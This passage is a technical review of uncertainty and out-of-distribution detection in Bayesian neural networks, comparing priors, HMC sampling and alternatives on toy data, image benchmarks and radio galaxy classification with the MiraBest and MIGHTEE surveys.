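| $(2, 2)$, a training input | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
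| $(0, 0)$ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| $(4, 4)$ | 0.22 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| $(4, 0)$ | 2.00 | 1.32 | 1.00 |

The RBF kernel gives similar uncertainty at all three unfamiliar inputs. The linear model is more certain halfway between the training inputs than at the training inputs, because a straight line that fits both ends can vary little in the middle. The ReLU network shows the same pattern more weakly. The linear model and the ReLU network are both most uncertain at $(4, 0)$, which lies off the line through the training data and so differs from $(2, 2)$ in a direction that the data do not constrain.

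### Clusters and rings

D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters centred on the two training inputs in this example. They compared infinitely wide networks with different depths and activation functions, including ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent and the cosine, as well as RBF networks, whose units each respond to inputs near a centre. All of these networks could fit the labels, but their uncertainty away from the clusters differed greatly.

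With ReLU, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs. The cosine network's uncertainty looked nearly the same as the RBF kernel's, because its kernel is an RBF kernel plus a term that quickly vanishes for inputs away from the origin. The RBF network also did well near the data, but its uncertainty shrank farther away. Its centres have a Gaussian prior, so few units respond to very distant inputs and the functions differ little there. With a wider prior on the centres, the uncertainty shrinks only at greater distances.

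A second dataset had 50 points on two concentric rings. A good detector should be uncertain in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. In this comparison, only the RBF kernel and the RBF network were uncertain in both places, and ReLU networks were not.

D'Angelo and Henning use these results to identify two properties of a prior that help with detecting unfamiliar inputs. The prior should give every input the same uncertainty before training, and the covariance between two outputs should fall as their inputs move apart. Bayes' rule provides neither property. In their thought experiment, a model contains only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one function, no posterior uncertainty remains, even about inputs unlike any in the training set.

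### The same patterns in finite networks

D'Angelo and Henning then used HMC to check finite-width networks on the same small problems. They ran five chains of 5,000 iterations with 50 leapfrog steps each, discarded the first 1,000 iterations and collected 1,000 samples in total. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty maps resembled those of the infinite networks.

They also repeated the cluster problem as classification, which has no exact solution even for a Gaussian process. Predictions from samples of a ReLU network with five hidden units agreed with one another in regions without training data. A cosine network with 100 units and an RBF network with 500 gave more useful uncertainty estimates.

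The comparison is visual, and some of the chains were probably too short. At a width of 100, the step size was 0.0001, so each iteration covered a simulated time of 0.005. The quarter-turn rule from the ResNet-20 experiment would require a time of 1.57 for a bias with a prior variance of one. If the particle's mass is one, 5,000 random moves of about 0.005 total roughly $0.005 \times \sqrt{5000} \approx 0.35$, about a third of the bias's prior standard deviation. The networks with five units used a step ten times as large, so their chains could move about 3.5. The HMC evidence is therefore stronger for the very narrow networks, while the exact results do not depend on any chain.

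### Detection on digits and photographs

The usual score for a detector is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

D'Angelo and Henning computed it for exact Gaussian processes trained on 1,000 MNIST images to tell two digits apart. The unfamiliar inputs were images of the other eight digits or of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The figures are averages over five pairs of digits.

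| Kernel | Test accuracy | Score, other digits | Score, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, $\ell = 1$ | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, $\ell = 5$ | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, $\ell = 10$ | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The RBF kernel has both desired properties but is no better than ReLU here. On other digits, the scores vary between pairs by about 0.06, far more than the gap between $\ell = 5$ and ReLU. On clothing, ReLU has the best score in the table.

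D'Angelo and Henning explain that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity between images. Some pictures of clothing are closer to a training digit than some test digits are. As a result, new digits look unfamiliar with a short length scale, and clothing looks familiar with a long one. They do not explain why the ReLU kernel does so well. One possible reason is that it has a larger prior variance for longer input vectors, and clothing produces longer vectors because it fills more of the frame than a thin pen stroke does. If so, the score depends on a difference that happens to exist between these two datasets.

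The argument from clusters and rings therefore does not apply directly to images, but it does show that exact inference with a ReLU network gives no general reason to expect good detection of unfamiliar inputs.

For photographs, the best evidence on a near-exact posterior comes from Izmailov and colleagues' ResNet-20 of April 2021. They measured confidence by the probability of the most likely class, using CIFAR-10 for familiar images and CIFAR-100 or SVHN house numbers for unfamiliar ones.

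| Method | Score, CIFAR-100 | Score, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.882 | 0.991 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features in a trained network lie from the average features of each class.

HMC's lead over the ensemble on CIFAR-100 is too small to matter. Its lead on house numbers is clearer, but it still misranks about one pair in eight, compared with one in 110 for the Mahalanobis method. House numbers should be the easier test because they look very different from animals and vehicles. Accurate sampling did not make this network a strong detector.

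The specialised methods also have weaknesses. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tried to detect dogs. The Mahalanobis method scored 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats.

Errors in a benchmark can also make detection scores misleading. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class that the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the detection score from 0.326 to 0.911.

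### Flagging an image without classifying it correctly

HMC recognized images of house numbers as unfamiliar fairly well, but it classified corrupted photographs worse than the ensemble did. Both can happen because a model can detect unfamiliar images just by being more uncertain about them than about familiar ones, but to classify an image correctly it must give the correct class the highest average probability.

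Suppose a posterior has ten sampled networks, each completely confident in its answer. On a clean photograph of a dog, nine choose "dog". Heavy noise in the photograph affects the networks differently because their random weights differ, so three choose "dog", four choose "cat" and the rest choose other classes. The average gives "cat" a probability of 0.4. On an image of a house number, at most four networks agree on any class. A rule that flags every image with a confidence below 0.5 would pass the clean dog and flag the other two images. The networks' disagreement on the noisy dog causes the model to misclassify it, but also lowers the confidence enough for the rule to flag it.

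Izmailov and colleagues note that a wide prior may favour networks that are nearly all overconfident, but that averaging their predictions can still give well-calibrated results if the networks disagree on the inputs they tend to get wrong.

Random weights do not guarantee that the networks will disagree. If a corruption pushes most of them towards the same wrong class, their average prediction will be wrong with high confidence. The CIFAR-100 and SVHN scores cannot rule this out for corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, because they were measured on different images. HMC's poor log-likelihood under the strongest corruptions suggests that its confidence often did not fall enough.

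Infinitely wide networks show a clearer separation between accuracy and confidence. In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared an ordinary convolutional network with the Gaussian process for the same architecture, training both on CIFAR-10. They used a proper classification likelihood, so they had to sample from the posterior.

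| Measure | Ordinary network | Infinitely wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| Calibration error, clean | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| Accuracy, strongest fog | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Calibration error, strongest fog | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| Average confidence, CIFAR-100 | 0.812 | 0.474 |
| Average confidence, SVHN | 0.718 | 0.463 |

Under strong fog, the two models are equally inaccurate, but the infinite network's confidence is much closer to its accuracy. This is evidence for Bayesian averaging, although both models are far less accurate than a ResNet-20.

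The infinite network is less confident on familiar images too, so its low confidence on unfamiliar images does not by itself mean that it detects them well. Its average confidence on clean photographs must lie between 0.58 and 0.64, because average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the calibration error. It therefore falls by 0.12 to 0.18 on house numbers. If the ordinary network is overconfident at every level, its average confidence falls from 0.86 to 0.72, a similar drop. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network's confidence falls by only 0.05 and the infinite network's by at least 0.10, so the infinite network may have an advantage there.

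### Does good generalisation conflict with detection?

D'Angelo and Henning argue that a prior that helps a model generalise can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their example is a sine wave observed over a limited range. A model whose kernel allows only periodic functions had a mean squared error of 0.014 on test data, compared with 0.029 for one with an RBF kernel, though both errors varied a lot between runs. Unlike the RBF model, the periodic model still had low predictive uncertainty far outside the observed range.

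The variance formula explains this, because the periodic kernel with period $p$ treats $x_i + p$ as identical to the training input $x_i$. The uncertainty at $x_i + p$ is therefore exactly the same as at $x_i$, however far $x_i + p$ lies from the other training inputs.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of detection. If the aim is to find inputs that were rare in training, the periodic model fails. If the aim is to find untrustworthy predictions, which is more important, the model fails if the function stops repeating outside the observed range. If the function keeps repeating, the distant predictions are good and a warning would be a false alarm. The same considerations apply to the EmpCov prior, which largely ignores variation that never occurred in training.

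Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about network design. Engineers build convolutional networks so that harmless changes to the input, such as moving an object, do not affect the prediction, which means the prediction cannot be used to detect those changes.

One experiment measured the drawbacks of training a model to be uncertain. It compared a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way with one also trained to give uniform predictions on a separate collection of images, a method called outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection of most unfamiliar classes but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%.

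Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, prove a version of this trade-off. They derive a lower bound on the loss on corrupted images that rises as a model's predictions on unknown classes become more uniform, if the available models cannot treat corrupted images and images of unknown classes very differently. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, so the theorem implies lower confidence in the correct class but not necessarily a wrong answer. In their experiments, some leading detection methods also lost about 15% in accuracy under slight noise.

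The theorem covers methods that use class confidence as the detection score. Zhang and colleagues avoid the conflict by training a separate measure of uncertainty for unknown classes. They report the best detection on standard benchmarks with no loss of accuracy on corrupted images, but their method needs outlier examples during training. The conflict therefore seems to come from using the same number for classification and detection. The standard Bayesian model average has this problem if its class confidence is the only detection score, but the disagreement between its sampled networks could serve as a second score.

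### More data and newer priors

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement between sampled networks becomes a less reliable sign of unfamiliar images as the training set grows, because the posterior narrows and the networks agree more, even about those images. They took features from an ImageNet network, trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated its posterior with a Gaussian. With more training images, detection got worse and its performance approached that of the MAP estimate.

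This argument assumes that data constrain every weight. In the digit classifier, they don't constrain the weights on border pixels, so disagreement about inputs with bright borders never disappears. D'Angelo and Henning also note that uncertainty outside the region of the training data may remain even with infinite data. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, only the last layer was random, and its features probably varied in every direction across the training photographs. A full posterior can thus keep some ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

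Results on small datasets are consistent with the part of the argument that holds. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the Bayesian detection scores outperformed the corresponding scores from ordinary networks.

Good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good detection of unfamiliar inputs. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) compared six methods on synthetic two-class problems. All were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the four that used neural networks was consistently uncertain about inputs far from the training data.

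Other recent work tries to build the desired behaviour into the model. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) keeps Gaussian priors on the weights of a network with one hidden layer, but learns the activation function and the prior variances so that the network behaves like a chosen Gaussian process. It then samples the posterior with HMC. D'Angelo and Henning had warned that some earlier methods with the same goal match the chosen process only on a set of inputs that the researcher specifies in advance, which may not include unfamiliar inputs.

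In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) add a fixed random function to each trainable network in a group. They train each network to cancel its random function on the data, and use whatever remains elsewhere as the measure of uncertainty. In a synthetic regression, random ReLU networks left almost no uncertainty between clusters of training points. Random functions that approximate an RBF kernel preserved it, and the uncertainty grew with distance from the data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues recommend this kernel when ordinary distance is a meaningful measure of similarity, which it is not for raw images.

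## Radio galaxy classification with data from other surveys

Each new radio telescope produces images that differ from those of older ones, so astronomers need classifiers that cope with covariate shift or at least reveal it. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (Mohan and Scaife, 2024) compared HMC on this problem with several methods that need less computation. HMC was among the best calibrated, and only its scores clearly separated the training survey's galaxies from both optical images and images from another radio survey.

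### Two classes of galaxy and 584 training images

The black hole at the centre of a radio galaxy emits jets that form lobes, and both the jets and the lobes glow at radio wavelengths. In 1974, Fanaroff and Riley divided these galaxies into two classes. In class I, the brightest regions lie less than halfway from the centre to the edge, and in class II they lie farther out.

The training images come from a collection that Porter and Scaife (2023) describe in *MiraBest*. The collection has 1,256 images of 150 by 150 pixels from FIRST, a survey with the Very Large Array telescope. Mohan and Scaife used the 833 galaxies that astronomers had confidently labelled as one of the two classes. They used 584 for training, 145 for validation and 104 for testing.

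The network has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, with 232,444 weights and biases. For HMC, each weight and bias had a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, which performed best on the validation set out of four values between 0.001 and 1. Two chains ran for 200,000 iterations of 50 leapfrog steps each, which took 170 hours on two GPUs. The other methods were variational inference, dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and a Laplace approximation applied only to the last layer.

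### A cold posterior effect that HMC did not show

This comparison grew out of a problem with variational inference. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification*, Mohan, Scaife and colleagues (2022) reached only about 55% accuracy until they multiplied the penalty for distance from the prior by 1/100, which is equivalent to counting every galaxy a hundred times while leaving the prior unchanged. They suspected this was necessary because astronomers had selected the training set so carefully that its labels were cleaner than the likelihood implies.

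HMC can test whether the labels or the prior make cooling necessary. If they do, even an accurate sample from the ordinary posterior should predict badly. Mohan and Scaife (2023), in *MCMC to address model misspecification in Deep Learning classification of Radio Galaxies*, found that HMC needed no cooling. Its error rate was 6.7% at a temperature of one, while variational inference with a Gaussian prior had an error rate of 13.0% even when cooled to 0.01. They attributed the problem to the variational family, because a Gaussian approximates this posterior poorly.

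However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of the variational family. The prior for variational inference had a standard deviation of 0.01, a tenth of that used for HMC. In the 2024 study, with the same kind of Gaussian, prior width and temperature, variational inference had an error rate of about 4% after 40 minutes of training instead of 12. Much of the earlier 13% error rate was therefore probably due to poor optimisation.

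Cooling was still needed after these improvements. In *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, Mohan and Scaife (2025) switched to iVON, an optimiser that accounts for the geometry of the Gaussian family, and still got the best results from a cold posterior, though at a milder temperature of 0.1. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) also reports a pronounced cold posterior effect for mean-field inference on image benchmarks. Both results fit the 2023 explanation, but by 2024 Mohan and Scaife were calling the cause an open question. The HMC result supports the narrower claim that, on this task, the effect comes from the approximation and not from the posterior itself.

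### Error rates and calibration on familiar galaxies

Mohan and Scaife measured calibration with the uncertainty calibration error, which replaces confidence with the entropy of the averaged prediction. The entropy is $-\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$, where $\bar p_c$ is the average probability of class $c$ over the posterior samples, and they rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. As with the expected calibration error, they then sorted the galaxies into bins and averaged the gaps across bins. Each gap is the difference between a bin's average rescaled entropy and the average share of posterior samples that misclassify its galaxies. Both columns below are percentages, and lower is better.

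| Method | Error rate | Uncertainty calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 4.16 ± 0.45 | 14.76 ± 0.95 |
| HMC, no augmentation | 6.24 ± 0.45 | 12.65 ± 0.01 |
| Variational inference | 3.94 ± 0.01 | 12.77 ± 6.11 |
| Variational inference, no augmentation | 3.84 ± 0.01 | 12.32 ± 6.36 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 8.85 ± 2.09 | 23.84 ± 3.54 |
| Dropout | 7.88 ± 2.81 | 25.75 ± 4.44 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 7.69 ± 0.27 | 24.41 |
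| Single trained network | 5.76 | not reported |

Mohan and Scaife call HMC without augmentation the best-calibrated method. Variational inference has a slightly lower average calibration error, but its results varied widely between runs. Both have much lower calibration error than the other three methods.

However, a perfectly calibrated model can get a poor score on this measure. If every sampled network gives a class a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, the error is 0.10, but the entropy divided by its maximum, $\log 2$, is 0.47. Scores on this measure are therefore not comparable with the calibration errors from the photograph experiments.

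The differences in accuracy are small. On the test set of 104 galaxies, HMC with augmentation made about four mistakes, the single network six and the ensemble eight. It is unusual for an ensemble to do worse than a single network. In the 2023 study, which used no augmentation, an ordinary network had a lower error rate (3.3%) than HMC (6.7%). These results do not establish that HMC classifies familiar galaxies better than ordinary training.

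The HMC run has weaknesses. Mohan and Scaife checked $\hat{R}$ only for the last layer. Accuracy and likelihood levelled off only by the 100,000th iteration, and up to half of the samples may come from before then, because they kept every thousandth iteration and report 200 samples, as many as a whole chain yields if nothing is discarded.

### The energy score

To detect shift, Mohan and Scaife used the energy score from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). It combines the network's class scores $f_i(x)$ into one number:

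$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

Unfamiliar inputs should have higher energy. Two inputs can have different energies even when their class probabilities are the same, because adding the same amount to every class score changes the energy but not the probabilities. In one example from the 2020 paper, a network gave a familiar image a confidence of 1.0 and a house number 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

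Mohan and Scaife computed the energy for each posterior sample of a Bayesian neural network and then averaged the results. The order of these steps matters. The table shows three imaginary galaxies, each classified by two sampled networks.

| Class scores, first network | Class scores, second network | Average probability of class I | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −5 | 5, −5 | 1.00 | −5.00 |
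| 5, −5 | −5, 5 | 0.50 | −5.00 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The networks' predictions for the second galaxy completely contradict each other, so the averaged prediction is as uncertain as possible, but the two galaxies have the same averaged energy. The averaged energy does not measure disagreement between networks, and that disagreement is the usual reason for expecting Bayesian averaging to detect unfamiliar inputs.

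With exact inference and two classes, the energy depends only on the gap between the two class scores, $d = f_1 - f_2$. In general,

$$E(x) = -\frac{f_1 + f_2}{2} - \log\left(2\cosh\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

The probabilities depend only on $d$, so the training data do not constrain the output weights that determine $f_1 + f_2$. Under the Gaussian prior, these weights have mean zero and are independent of the other weights. Both properties still hold in the posterior, so the first term averages to zero. The second term is close to $-|d|/2$ when $|d|$ is large. A low average energy therefore means the individual networks are confident, whether or not they agree with each other.

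### Optical galaxies and a second radio survey

Mohan and Scaife tested two kinds of shift. For the first, they used 104 optical images of galaxies from GalaxyMNIST, which look quite different from radio images and belong to neither class. For the second, they used MIGHTEE, a set of 117 radio galaxies observed with the MeerKAT telescope, which has a different resolution and sensitivity. Five experts had assigned these galaxies to the same two classes, so MIGHTEE is close to a pure covariate shift.

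HMC and variational inference separated the optical images well from the MiraBest test galaxies. The two sets of energies overlapped considerably for the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation. Only HMC also clearly separated MIGHTEE from MiraBest. Mohan and Scaife suggest that ordinary training does not shape the energies well enough, whereas HMC samples directly from an energy surface defined by the posterior. However, that surface is a function of the weights and the detection score is a function of the image, so sampling the surface well does not guarantee a useful detection score.

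The 2025 follow-up reports that, in the same HMC results, the MIGHTEE galaxies have lower energies than the MiraBest ones. A detector that flags high energies, as intended, would catch the optical images but rate galaxies from the new telescope as more similar to the training data than galaxies from the training survey itself. To catch both, it would also have to flag unusually low energies. The published evidence for the separation consists of histograms and includes no detection scores for such a rule.

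Mohan and Scaife note that MIGHTEE contains the same types of object as the training data, which could explain similar energies but not lower ones. The formula above suggests two possible causes. Brighter or more extended sources could produce larger class scores and so a wider gap. Random weights that had no effect in training could also add a random amount to $d$, and because $\log\cosh$ curves upwards, a zero-mean addition lowers the average energy. Neither cause would explain why the optical images have higher energies, and the studies do not test either.

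Variational inference with iVON had a calibration error of 8.4%, lower than HMC's, and an error rate of 3.1% after 25 minutes of training. It still distinguished the optical images, but despite its better calibration, it was worse at detecting MIGHTEE data than the earlier variational method.

In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) compared the HMC network's uncertainty with that of a different classifier. They asked astronomers to relabel the MiraBest images and used the spread of the answers to calibrate this classifier, which returns a set of plausible classes for each galaxy, with more classes when it is less certain. The size of the set had a correlation of only 0.15 with the HMC network's entropy. Walls and colleagues argue that the entropy cannot reflect human disagreement about labels. The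 HMC network was also trained only on confidently labelled galaxies, so it had little chance to learn which shapes are ambiguous. The astronomers' answers were an imperfect standard too, since several chose class II whenever they were unsure.

### No accuracy figures for the shifted galaxies

Neither the 2024 study nor its follow-up reports how accurately HMC classifies the MIGHTEE galaxies, although expert labels exist, so the result cannot be compared with HMC's poor accuracy on corrupted photographs. The closest comparison is the ResNet-20 experiment on detecting house numbers, where HMC also did better than an ensemble.

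This shift reduces the accuracy of ordinary networks. Slijepcevic, Scaife and colleagues prepared the MIGHTEE labels. In *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2023), they trained a ResNet on MiraBest and tested it on both surveys. They also tested a version pretrained on about 100,000 unlabelled radio images.

| Network trained on MiraBest | Error on MiraBest | Error on MIGHTEE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.5% | 14.7% |
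| With earlier training on unlabelled images | 2.0% | 14.0% |

The ordinary network's error rate is nearly three times as high on MIGHTEE as on MiraBest. Pretraining on unlabelled images removes more than half of the errors on MiraBest but hardly any on MIGHTEE, so HMC's low error rate on MiraBest is weak evidence of how it would perform on MIGHTEE. If HMC's error rate rises similarly, its low energies on MIGHTEE would be misleading as well as unexpected.

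### Black corners and unconstrained weights

The MiraBest images have constant borders. Porter and Scaife set every pixel below a noise threshold to zero, then blackened everything outside a circle 150 pixels across. This circular mask covers the same 4,800 or so of the 22,500 pixels (21%) in every image, even if the image is rotated.

The mask alone does not leave any filter weights unconstrained, because the first four layers are convolutional. The fully connected layers come after the image has shrunk to a 7-by-7 grid with 32 channels. Even a corner cell of that grid depends on a block of about 61 by 61 pixels, much of which lies inside the mask's circle.

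The small training set is a more serious source of unconstrained weights. Each of the 120 neurons in the first fully connected layer has 1,569 weights, including a bias. For any given filters, 584 training images leave at least 985 directions per neuron with their prior distribution, by the same count as for the small sets of digits. The total is at least 118,200 directions, about half the number of weights in the network. Training on rotated copies would reduce this number. HMC's error rate fell from 6.2% to 4.2% with rotations, but this is a difference of only two galaxies.

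The chains ran long enough for these weights to become random. Each iteration covers a simulated time of $50 \times 0.0001 = 0.005$. If the particle's mass is one, each iteration multiplies the old value along an unconstrained direction by $\cos(0.005/0.1) \approx 0.99875$ and adds random noise. The starting value therefore fades over about 800 of the 200,000 iterations.

The sampled networks thus have many of the random weights that could reduce accuracy under shift, but it is unknown whether MIGHTEE images activate them enough to do so. One could test this directly, without a new HMC run, by classifying the 117 labelled galaxies with the existing samples and comparing the accuracy with that of a single network of the same design.
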